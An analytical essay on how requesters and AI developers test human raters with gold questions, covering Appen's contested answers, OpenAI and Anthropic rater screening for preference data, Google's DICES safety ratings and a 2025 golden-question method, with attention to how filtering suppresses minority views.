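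The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold and 75.5 when one image in five was visible gold. The researchers then designed an improved version, which tested raters often at first and less often later. It showed them their running accuracy, paid bonuses for good work and gave anyone who failed a test another one immediately. It blocked raters who failed three tests in a row if their average was also too low. The average score with this version was 79.3.

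The improved version changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one helped. Some of the gain may also have come from raters leaving, since many in the visible-gold groups stopped after a few images, apparently because of the quality checks. The pool was also unusual because every rater had already qualified for this type of work.

Visible gold clearly helps honest raters, because they can report a faulty gold answer only if they know they were tested. But raters can easily recognize a revealed question later, so the requester still needs new ones. The experiment avoided disputes about the right answer by leaving out potentially ambiguous faces, such as those of statues and cartoon characters. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are ambiguous and leave open how visible gold should work when several answers are valid.

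### How contesting an answer changes the set

CrowdFlower's raters could contest a gold answer, and Appen's still can. The requester sees what share of raters missed each question and what share contested it. Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* gives the example of a tweet the requester had marked neutral. Every rater called it negative, and the manual instructs the requester to correct the key. If too many raters miss and contest the questions, the system pauses the job.

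The requester can also disable a question that is "too ambiguous to be a fair test", in the words of Appen's guide. The software then recalculates the scores, and raters removed because of that question can return to work. This protects careful raters from losing work because of someone else's mistake.

However, withdrawing disputed questions changes what the gold set covers. Suppose a set contains 70 clear-cut questions, which careful raters miss 5% of the time, and 30 contested questions, which they miss 40% of the time. Twenty careful raters answer each question, and the requester withdraws every question that six or more of them missed. By the binomial formula, a contested question has an 87% chance of removal and a clear-cut one about 0.03%. On average, about four contested questions survive, so their share of the set falls from 30% to 5%. If the requester repeats the process with another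 twenty raters, an average of fewer than one contested question would remain.

Each withdrawal in this example was a reasonable response to an unfair question, but together they removed almost every item on which careful raters disagree. The requester ended up testing mostly clear-cut items without ever deciding to. The raters' average gold accuracy would rise from about 85% to 95% without anyone becoming more careful, so the higher score would not be proof of better work on contested items.

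Changing the key to the majority's answer, instead of withdrawing the question, would still penalize the minority for their views. Appen suggests accepting several answers on subjective questions. For instance, a tweet might count as either "slightly positive" or "highly positive", and a rater who called it negative would still fail. This also works for comparing two replies when raters agree that A is better but disagree about how much. If they disagree about which reply is better, accepting both answers means nobody can fail the question.

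Aroyo and Welty studied how people label relationships between things mentioned in a text, and challenged the assumption that every gold item has a single right answer. They found that disagreement on some tasks reflected ambiguity in the text itself, and argued that requesters should treat it as information. A system that withdraws disputed gold items removes that information from the test set, although the same ambiguity remains in the ordinary work.

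Oleson and colleagues wrote that their method assumes each item has one unambiguous answer, and they excluded highly subjective tasks.

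## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2019 to 2022: agreement with trusted raters and researchers as the standard

Oleson and colleagues had excluded highly subjective tasks, but OpenAI and Anthropic needed raters for that kind of work when they began training language models on people's choices between pieces of text. OpenAI first tested raters on items where trusted raters agreed, and later compared raters' answers with its researchers' own. Anthropic tried checks based on agreement and gave them up. The companies' papers from 2019 to 2022 remain among the most detailed public accounts of how large AI developers chose their raters.

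### Benchmarks from trusted raters

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and in the other two it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Raters picked the best of four versions of each text. OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices, then used it to train the language model.

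OpenAI hired Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to collect the choices. Scale had to change its usual quality system because the tasks were subjective and OpenAI wanted labels quickly. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labeled many items. Scale used the items on which several of these raters agreed as gold questions, which the paper calls benchmarks. It mixed the benchmarks into the work of freelance raters and removed those who did badly on them. How often a freelancer saw a benchmark depended partly on their record so far. Scale also sometimes checked answers against a small number of labels from the OpenAI researchers.

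A benchmark answer was correct only in that people Scale trusted had agreed on it. Like programmatic gold, this method favors clear-cut items. Suppose half of all items are clear-cut, with 90% of careful raters picking the same version, and half are contested, with raters split 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four versions. If three trusted raters had to agree on each benchmark, a careful freelancer would match about 83% of the benchmark answers but agree with another careful freelancer on only 56% of ordinary items. Benchmark scores would therefore overstate how much careful raters agreed on the labels in the dataset.

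The benchmarks also added to the cost, because OpenAI did not train on the answers to them. In a short training run, finding good raters could easily take more labels than the training.

An earlier version of the job asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which made raters even harder to check. Two good raters would use the scale differently, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could pass the filter by giving those numbers. Asking raters to choose the best of four prevented this, though a rater who guessed would still match a quarter of the answers.

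### How a changing model exposed the tests

CrowdFlower's raters learned to recognize gold questions by seeing them repeatedly, but in OpenAI's project the benchmarks became recognizable because they stayed the same while the ordinary items changed.

Scale built the benchmarks from text by the original language model. Training started from an exact copy of that model, so at first the benchmarks looked like the ordinary items and were effective honeypots. But OpenAI collected many of its labels "online", meaning raters judged the latest version of the model while it was still learning from their earlier choices. As the model's style changed, the ordinary items looked less and less like the benchmarks.

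The difference could be easy to see in the paper's samples. In one passage, three characters walk up to a police station counter where a constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with flat dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer. A version trained to be cheerful had the constable smile at the visitors or wave them in with twinkling eyes. A rater who had spent the day reading cheerful continuations could guess that four flat ones were a test. Four summaries in looser wording would also have stood out, because the fully trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

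Ziegler and colleagues report that the benchmarks became distinguishable, but not that raters took advantage of this. Old benchmarks would have been a problem even if nobody had recognized them, because training made the summaries much more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries by each model from each of the two sources. The original model got six right for Reddit posts and six for news articles, while the trained model got 26 and 29. A rater who is good at spotting invented facts would do well on benchmarks full of them, but that skill is less useful when nearly every summary is accurate and the choice depends on what to include.

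Refreshing the benchmarks would have required Scale's trusted raters to label new items each time the model changed. Quality checks were already lagging behind training. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might have gone into the reward model, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They planned to switch to batches, in which raters would label a large set of outputs from a fixed version of the model before it was trained further. That would give trusted raters time to prepare benchmarks from the same version.

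### How ambiguity hides careless raters

OpenAI gave 5% of the items to five raters each. Two researchers later labeled 100 of these items, all from the original model, to measure how often people chose the same one of four versions.

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
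| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but its detailed table lists them as the agreement between pairs of raters. After a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement between two researchers was just under 0.5 on both tasks, while agreement between two raters was 0.17 for continuations and 0.28 for summaries.

The researchers had designed the tasks and tried to do them honestly, but they still chose different versions nearly four times in ten. Ziegler and colleagues point out that this ambiguity also makes it hard to detect problem raters quickly. Suppose a requester scores raters against a researcher's choices. If the items are clear-cut and a careful rater matches 90% of them, six items are enough to tell that rater from someone who guesses. If a careful rater matches only 40%, close to the figures in the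 table, the requester needs about 100 items to keep the risks of rejecting a careful rater and accepting a guesser each near 5%. A careless rater could submit a lot of work in the meantime.

They suggest asking less ambiguous questions. For example, raters could describe what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best one. Two raters might disagree about which problem is most serious but still accept that both problems are real. A later study, *Safe RLHF* (2023), supports this idea. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also agreed more with the researchers. Helpfulness and safety can still conflict, but with separate questions the developer decides how to balance them, rather than each rater.

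The benchmarks also did not reveal a shortcut that many raters seem to have used. The raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They had an even stronger preference for summaries that copied the first three sentences. The instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to verify. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the intended quality. If the trusted raters took the same shortcut, other raters who took it would have scored well on the benchmarks.

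### Researchers as the answer key

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and tried to close this gap between raters and researchers. They defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and they hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. The researchers' choices were therefore the natural answer key.

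The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few raters before writing the instructions. New raters then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why, so these served as visible gold questions for preferences. The researchers kept the raters who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers' own choices.

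The checks continued after training. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters with each other. The researchers also labeled some items themselves, answered questions in a chat room and held video calls about disagreements. They paid raters by the hour and dismissed the lowest performers.

Raters now had only two summaries to choose from, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. On comparisons between summaries from one early model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The four-point gap is within the margin of error. Selection may also have contributed to it, because only raters could lose their jobs for often disagreeing with the researchers. Across all the training data, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

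Agreement also depended heavily on how hard the comparison was. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. They may have noticed details they had missed, or some may have gone along with a colleague's taste.

### What voting and filtering changed

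Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is less than simple arithmetic would predict. If all comparisons were equally difficult and raters made independent mistakes, the majority of three raters who each match the researcher 72% of the time would match

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81

or 81% of the time. A mixture of clear-cut and contested items could explain the smaller gain. Suppose raters match the researcher on 90% of clear-cut items and 54% of contested ones, and each type makes up half the work. The average is 72%. Voting raises the match to 97% on clear-cut items but only to 56% on contested ones, for an average of 77%. Other mixtures would fit the figures too, as would mistakes that several raters share. But the example shows the limit of voting, which corrects occasional slips and does little when opinion is almost evenly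 divided. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison anyway, so that it could cover more comparisons.

The researchers also tried to improve the data by removing some of it, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding raters with poorer agreement did not help either.

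Screening could still be useful despite this result. All these raters had passed the training stage and the worst had already gone, so those with "poorer agreement" were probably still fairly good. In a simple model where mistakes are random, a label's value is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that it is right. That gives 0.49 for a rater who is right 85% of the time and 0.09 for one who is right 65% of the time. The weaker rater's labels are worth about a fifth as much, but deleting them still loses information. A random clicker's labels are worth nothing on this measure, and the result provides little evidence about removing such raters.

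It also does not show that raters with low agreement held valuable minority views. To choose between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tested them only on labels that raters had given with high confidence. They set each rater's confidence threshold so that these labels would match the researchers' choices about 80% of the time. Learning a minority's taste would have done little to raise a reward model's score on this test.

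They also used a check that did not treat any answer as wrong. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a fixed early model. They tracked how often raters preferred each kind, since a change would suggest that the raters' standards were drifting. The proportion stayed roughly constant. This check can detect a shift in the raters' average preference, but it would miss two groups of raters drifting in opposite directions.

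### The InstructGPT screen

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the approach to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model had to handle requests of many kinds from OpenAI's customers, some of them on controversial subjects. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform, and selected them on four criteria:

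1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political material. The researchers measured agreement with their own labels.
2. Candidates ranked several replies to a customer's request by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote replies to sensitive requests that needed nuance, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7.
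4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average grade of 6 for the written replies. They called these soft cutoffs and made the final selection subjectively, using anonymized results.

For rankings, 75% is a demanding standard. In the earlier summarization project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If the same were true of replies to customers, a researcher who took a test of 100 comparisons with a colleague's answers as the key would have only about a 37% chance of scoring at least 75%. The tasks differed, and the researchers may have chosen easier items for the screen, but a soft cutoff makes sense if the people who wrote the key might fall short of a strict one.

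OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened raters did. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters.

If the screen had selected people with a common standard, the screened raters should have agreed with each other more than the unscreened raters did. One possible explanation is that the two groups saw different mixes of comparisons. The screened raters may also have noticed more sensitive details and weighed them differently, while the unscreened raters may have shared a simple habit such as preferring longer replies. The agreement figures alone don't show which group judged better.

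In another test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. This small drop suggests that the reward models had not simply learned the habits of a few individuals. But the test included only OpenAI's own raters, so it gives little evidence about people the screen had rejected.

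Overall results are also a weak test of a screen designed around sensitive content. Only 6.9% of the requests used to train the reward model contained such content. If the share was similar in the evaluation, the unscreened raters could have reversed their preference on half of the sensitive requests while changing the overall rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

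### Whose judgment the key enforced

Candidates in this screen lost marks for disagreeing with OpenAI's researchers about what was offensive or helpful. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive speech about many groups, and it asked candidates about their knowledge because it could not legally hire them by demographic criteria. The flagging test worked against that aim. If a text contained an insult that Bangladeshi readers would recognize but the researchers missed, a Bangladeshi candidate who correctly flagged it would lose marks, even though the candidate's knowledge would be most useful to the team in such a case.

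Ouyang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the model follows their own preferences as well as the raters', and that the raters do not represent everyone the model affects. Most comparisons received only one label because of cost, so the researchers could not tell which were contested. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

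The case for the screen is that a developer needs raters who will apply its policy. A small team can discuss difficult cases with the researchers every day, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of occasional workers. This fits a prescriptive task, and InstructGPT's raters were clearly doing more than reporting their own views. When they labeled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Raters who kept to the old priority during the final evaluations would have been making a mistake, whatever their personal opinion. (Any gold questions would also have needed a new answer key.)

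This defense is convincing where OpenAI had written down what it wanted. But in its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI also told raters to use their best judgment on difficult trade-offs. If a candidate and a researcher weigh such a trade-off differently, marking the candidate down enforces a preference that is not in the instructions.

### Anthropic's raters

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chose raters differently. The raters held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic gave some guidance, such as that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped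 that a large and varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with stricter checks.

The researchers started with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read samples of their conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and invited those who did well to continue. They hired others through Upwork after a similar light check and banned a small number whose work was very poor. The regular group eventually had about 30 members.

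Anthropic's researchers assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of replies, and they did not use agreement on labels as a filter. Their assumption is another form of the carry-over assumption, with writing in place of easy gold questions. It could favor fluent, educated writers over people who write plainly but judge just as well.

The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they described as poor. Corrected for chance, that is 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77% agreement in OpenAI's summarization project. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and OpenAI had trained its raters to match its own researchers. Agreement about harm was also low in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic study, in which one author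 and three reviewers judged how far attempts to make a model misbehave had succeeded. Their kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the scale to two categories.

Anthropic's researchers found gold questions hard to adapt to open-ended conversations, so they had raters review each other's conversations and choices instead. Agreement between the reviewer and the original rater was a poor guide to quality. Raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower scores, because the choice between replies was harder. A rater who asked for the capital of France would score higher than one who asked whether to tell a dying relative about a family quarrel. Paying or retaining raters according to these scores would have encouraged them to stick to easy questions.

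The models were also changing, about once a week in the final phase, so the comparisons kept changing too, as they had for Scale's benchmarks. The researchers then tried to judge how good raters were as conversation partners by how well they performed as reviewers, but the results did not match the researchers' own reading of the conversations.

The data still proved useful. A reward model trained on it scored 86% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which another team had reported an average human score of 75%. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which is plausible because a model trained on many people's choices can average out their individual errors. Bai and colleagues emphasize that they got their results without sophisticated quality controls. But they did not train a second model on labels from screened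 raters, so nobody knows whether screening would have produced a better model.

Anthropic's raters often preferred replies that contained broken web links, although the detailed instructions warned that the assistant had no internet access and often made up websites. Clear-cut gold questions would probably have helped, because whether a link works is a matter of fact. Anthropic could have tested whether raters checked links without imposing any view on how cautious or friendly a good reply should be. The reward model had a related fault, scoring a polished answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance on a question about US presidential elections.

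### What developers have disclosed since

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed public documents up to August 2025 on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail about raters came from the early projects. OpenAI's documents on GPT-4 and later models added nothing about how it hired, selected or prepared raters. According to its documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic used outside platforms to engage and manage data workers. Google made general statements about diversity and good practice for Gemini but did not describe any training or screening. The documents on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had no information on the subject.

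Meta disclosed more about Llama 2 in 2023. Candidate annotators took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, answered questions on sensitive topics, graded replies and wrote some of their own. Meta also checked whether their answers fitted its guidelines on sensitive topics, much like the InstructGPT screen. According to Chalkidis, these tests applied to people who wrote example replies, and it is unclear whether those who compared replies took them too. Meta did not return to the subject in its later reports.

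Chalkidis considers several explanations for the silence, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to new capabilities and a lack of new methods to report. Developers also increasingly replace human labels with feedback from AI models. They may still be testing raters, but without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a model learned from a broad range of people or from those who had passed a test of agreement with the developer.

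Some papers other than these model reports still describe their checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, states that 9.4% of the tasks in its training phase were attention tests. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) allowed raters to be excluded for failing attention checks or for agreeing too little with others. The study excluded one person, and the paper reports a main result of 72.4% without that person's 14 reviews and 72.3% with them. OpenAI could have published a similar comparison for InstructGPT by having some rejected candidates label the same replies as the people it hired.

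## The DICES safety ratings, 2023: expert gold labels against a hundred raters

OpenAI screened candidates against its researchers' own labels, and outsiders can't see how a broader group of people would have scored. Google's DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) allows that comparison for safety labels. It contains judgments of the same 350 chatbot conversations by in-house experts and by more than a hundred ordinary raters (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023).

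### How the researchers collected the ratings

In each conversation, a person tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply over at most five turns. The topics range from banter to race, politics and medicine. The researchers aimed for 120 raters in the United States, divided equally among twelve groups formed from three generations and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123, including 16 who identified as multiracial. Every rater judged every conversation, which would take almost twelve hours at the median pace of two minutes each.

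Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions would therefore rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

The expert labels came from Google's trust and safety staff, who write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labeled each conversation and five others verified the label. If the five saw the first label, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent judgments. The researchers chose the conversations so that half were labeled "safe" and half "unsafe".

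### Scoring the crowd against the experts

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the expert labels with the majority view of the 104 raters who remained after a quality check.

| | Expert: safe | Expert: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of all 350 conversations, so the crowd and the expert disagreed on 119 of them. In nearly all of those, the crowd was more lenient.

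Google did not screen these raters with the expert labels, and neither paper estimates the effect of doing so. A rater who always gave the crowd's answer would match the expert on 46% + 20% = 66% of conversations, and so would fail a 70% pass mark on the full set. On ten conversations drawn at random, the same rater would have a 54% chance of getting the seven matches needed to pass.

A gold set made up only of violations would be harsher on raters who agree with the crowd. The crowd agreed with the expert on 40% of the conversations that the expert called unsafe. On ten of those, a rater who followed the crowd would pass about 5% of the time, compared with 17% for a rater who flipped a coin, while one who clicked "unsafe" every time without reading would get a perfect score.

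Most real raters would have scored below 66%, because a majority vote averages out individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues put the agreement between individual raters and the experts at 0.20 on a chance-corrected scale like Krippendorff's alpha. Given how often raters chose each answer, this implies that the average rater matched the expert on just under 60% of conversations.

### Why the experts saw more danger

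The experts may notice harms that other people miss. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny", and the chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. The expert called this unsafe because of bias about an inherited attribute, while 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. Someone who reviews chatbots for a living may notice that the reply didn't challenge a racist premise, while others see a polite way of avoiding the question. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes roughly twice as often as raters did (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). Raters also answered fairly consistently on sexist conversations, which suggests they disagreed with the experts there and were not just confused.

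Alternatively, the experts may have been applying company policy while the raters reported what seemed unsafe to them. The raters' agreement with the experts was 0.40 on political affiliation and 0.31 on harmful content, but only 0.13 on policy-specific guidelines. Experts and raters cited those guidelines about equally often, but for different conversations. In one case, the chatbot joined in a user's plans for Fourth of July fireworks, and the expert marked the conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. The raters' form had a question about regulated goods, but fireworks laws vary by American state, and raters may have had no way of knowing what Google counted as regulated.

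If experts notice harms that raters miss, gold questions with feedback could train raters to notice them too. But if the experts are applying a policy, gold questions are fair only to raters who have been given it. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in expertise, where experts know the institution's rules and raters know from experience what hurts people. Policy seems the better explanation for the fireworks example, because few people would see a danger there without knowing a rule about it. The remark about Asian people is harder to classify, because a company's rule on bias may reflect what its experts have learned about harm.

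Some raters may also have misread the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* learns a simple model of each rater's labeling habits to separate misunderstandings from unclear policy and differences in values, and applies this method to DICES. One misunderstanding it describes is judging a whole exchange when the instructions ask only about the reply. The DICES form could have led raters to do this, because it highlighted the last reply but asked what "the conversation" contained. However, raters who counted the user's provocations would have been stricter than the experts, so this mistake could help explain the 4% but not the 30%, unless the experts made it.

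Experts also disagree with each other. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a dataset in which five experts rated each AI-generated image, and on average 4.09 of the five gave the same rating. DICES has only one expert label per conversation, so it can't show where Google's experts would have disagreed.

### Which conversations could serve as gold

Raters agreed with experts more on conversations that experts had graded "benign" or "extreme" than on those graded in between. But one "extreme" conversation still divided them. In it, a user worried that undocumented housekeepers would steal and then mocked foreign languages with racist gibberish, and the chatbot answered that translation was improving. Of the raters, 49% called this unsafe and 43% called it safe, partly because the severity grade covered the whole conversation, while raters judged only the mild last reply.

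The requester could remove the bias against the majority by using only the 231 conversations on which the expert and the crowd majority agreed. But about 70% of those are labeled safe, so a rater who always clicked "safe" would come within a fraction of a point of the pass mark. The requester would have to balance the safe and unsafe answers, as Le and colleagues recommended for search results. The raters were also far from unanimous on some of the 231.

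In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the user got back. The expert called this unsafe, as did 61 of the 104 raters, while 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. About 70% of Black raters called it unsafe. Wang and colleagues put the figure for White raters at 44%. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 36% and suggests that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the difference between the two groups. If this conversation were used as a gold question, a larger share of White raters than Black raters would lose points. Some of those who lost points might have missed the reference, and others might have understood it but seen nothing unsafe in the reply.

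### Agreement within and between groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (*GRASP*, 2023) tested whether such differences were systematic. For each demographic group, they measured how well its members agreed with each other and how well they agreed with everyone else, both corrected for chance. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio above 1 if the group has a shared view of its own. To see which results could be luck, they shuffled the demographic labels among the raters many times, recalculating the ratio each time. The table shows the combinations of race and gender that stood out.

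| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they leaned toward "safe", choosing it almost three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so this evidence doesn't support the idea of a shared view of safety among Asian women. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. The groups are small, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, only Latine women's agreement with everyone else and the ratio for White men remained significant in the table.

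All these figures are low, even within groups. They are close to the 0.20 for agreement between raters and experts, so after correcting for chance, a rater was about as likely to agree with the expert as with another rater. Prabhakaran and colleagues caution that this type of measure may overcorrect when one answer is much more common. Agreement with the experts varied little by race, from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latine raters. Many people in every group would therefore have failed a test scored against the experts' answers.

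*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), an analysis of four datasets, supports this account. It finds many polarizing items in two datasets on toxicity and hate speech, but finds that most items in DICES are not polarized. The earlier example of sixty raters against forty assumed two camps with settled values. In DICES, much of the disagreement seems to be between individuals, so a requester could not protect minority views just by recruiting from every demographic group and then filtering by agreement.

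### Removing raters without an answer key

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, without using the expert labels. They looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast, counting how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes. Wang and colleagues also treat calling many conversations nonsensical as a warning sign. Homan and colleagues, who are largely the same team, add disagreeing with other raters unusually often. They write that they inspected suspicious raters' answers by hand before removing anyone.

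A speed check could flag a sincere rater. Someone who finds a conversation harmless can quickly answer "no" to all 16 questions, while someone with a concern has to decide which questions it falls under. Fast raters may therefore include more people with a relaxed view of safety. People also speed up with practice. But it would be hard to read a conversation and answer 16 questions properly in under 30 seconds, so a rater who finished that quickly hundreds of times was probably not reading the conversations.

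Giving all 350 conversations the same label is stronger evidence of carelessness, because the set mixes harmless banter with violent threats and slurs. Only a person with extreme views could honestly label them all the same way. But Homan and colleagues describe a looser test, which flagged raters who "frequently" gave the same response. A sincere rater somewhat more permissive than the study's average White man might call 90% of the conversations safe and look suspicious under that test.

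Frequent disagreement is the riskiest reason to suspect a rater, because the researchers built DICES to record disagreement. Manual checks may have kept some sincere dissenters from being removed, but the papers don't report how many suspected raters were cleared.

### Whom the filter removed

The quality check removed 14 of the 61 men (23%) and 5 of the 62 women (8%), based on the published totals before and after it. If removal had nothing to do with gender, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The check also removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters, 5 of 30 White raters, 3 of 16 multiracial raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, and the men may have rushed more. Still, White men had the most distinctive views in the study and only nine of them remained, so removing even two or three could have changed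 the results for that group.

Other researchers can check this because the public release includes the raters Google removed. The version in the catalog of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, has 43,050 rows (350 conversations times 123 raters). It records demographics, answer times and expert labels, but no column marks the 19 who were removed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a similar practice for a later dataset on AI-generated images, which keeps the raters that attention checks identified as low-quality but leaves them out of the main results.

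Putting the 19 excluded raters back could change a majority label only where the leading answer was ahead by 19 votes or fewer, so the lynching conversation, at 61 to 35, would still be labeled unsafe. The effect on measured disagreement could be larger.

Fleisig and colleagues tested automatic filters on the DICES safety ratings, where the spammers were the 19 raters Google had flagged. The two better filters were most accurate when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters, or about two to five people. A third, CrowdTruth, scores raters by their agreement with others, with some allowance for ambiguous items. It quickly reduced the variety of opinion in the data and pulled the average labels away from those of the unflagged raters. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that such filters often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

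Their study treats Google's flags as correct, but one of Google's reasons for flagging people was that they gave identical answers. The study's finding that recognizable spammers tend to repeat one answer is therefore partly circular.

The removed raters' answers on clear-cut conversations can help show whether the flags were right. A removed rater who distinguished banter from obvious threats as well as everyone else did, and differed from the others only on contested conversations, was probably sincere. One who did no better than chance on the clear-cut conversations was probably careless.

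## Golden questions chosen by a reward model, 2025: keeping only clear-cut safety items

Answers on clear-cut conversations can help separate careless raters from sincere dissenters, but someone must first decide which conversations are clear-cut. Google could do this for DICES by comparing its experts' labels with those of more than a hundred raters. A developer with a hundred thousand unlabeled pairs of chatbot replies can't afford that. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a reward model to find the clear-cut pairs. It also worked out how raters might adjust their effort when their pay depends on gold questions.

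Four of the same researchers had already concluded in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that expert checks on raters' work perform poorly for preference labels, partly because raters differ from one another.

### Effort as a hidden choice

In the model, each rater has an effort level θ between 0 and 1 that the company can't observe. Liu and colleagues give two versions for preference labels. In the first, a rater reads an item properly with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. A rater who reads properly picks reply A with probability p, the share of attentive people who prefer A. The overall chance of picking A is therefore

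P(A) = θ × p + (1 − θ) × ½

Contested items make poor gold questions under this formula. If 95% of attentive people prefer A, a rater who always reads picks A 95% of the time, and one who never reads picks it 50% of the time. If attentive people split 60 to 40, those rates are 60% and 50%. If they split evenly, both rates are 50%, so effort makes no difference. For a rater who reads four items in five, one answer to the 95% item gives about as much evidence of effort as 41 answers to the 60% item.

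The formula also treats every attentive rater as a random draw from the population. The forty minority raters in the earlier example are careful, but when contested gold questions are keyed to the majority view, they match the key less often than coin flips would. Their best-fitting effort level is therefore zero. Liu and colleagues recognize that differing opinions break the model in this way, which is one reason they avoid uncertain questions.

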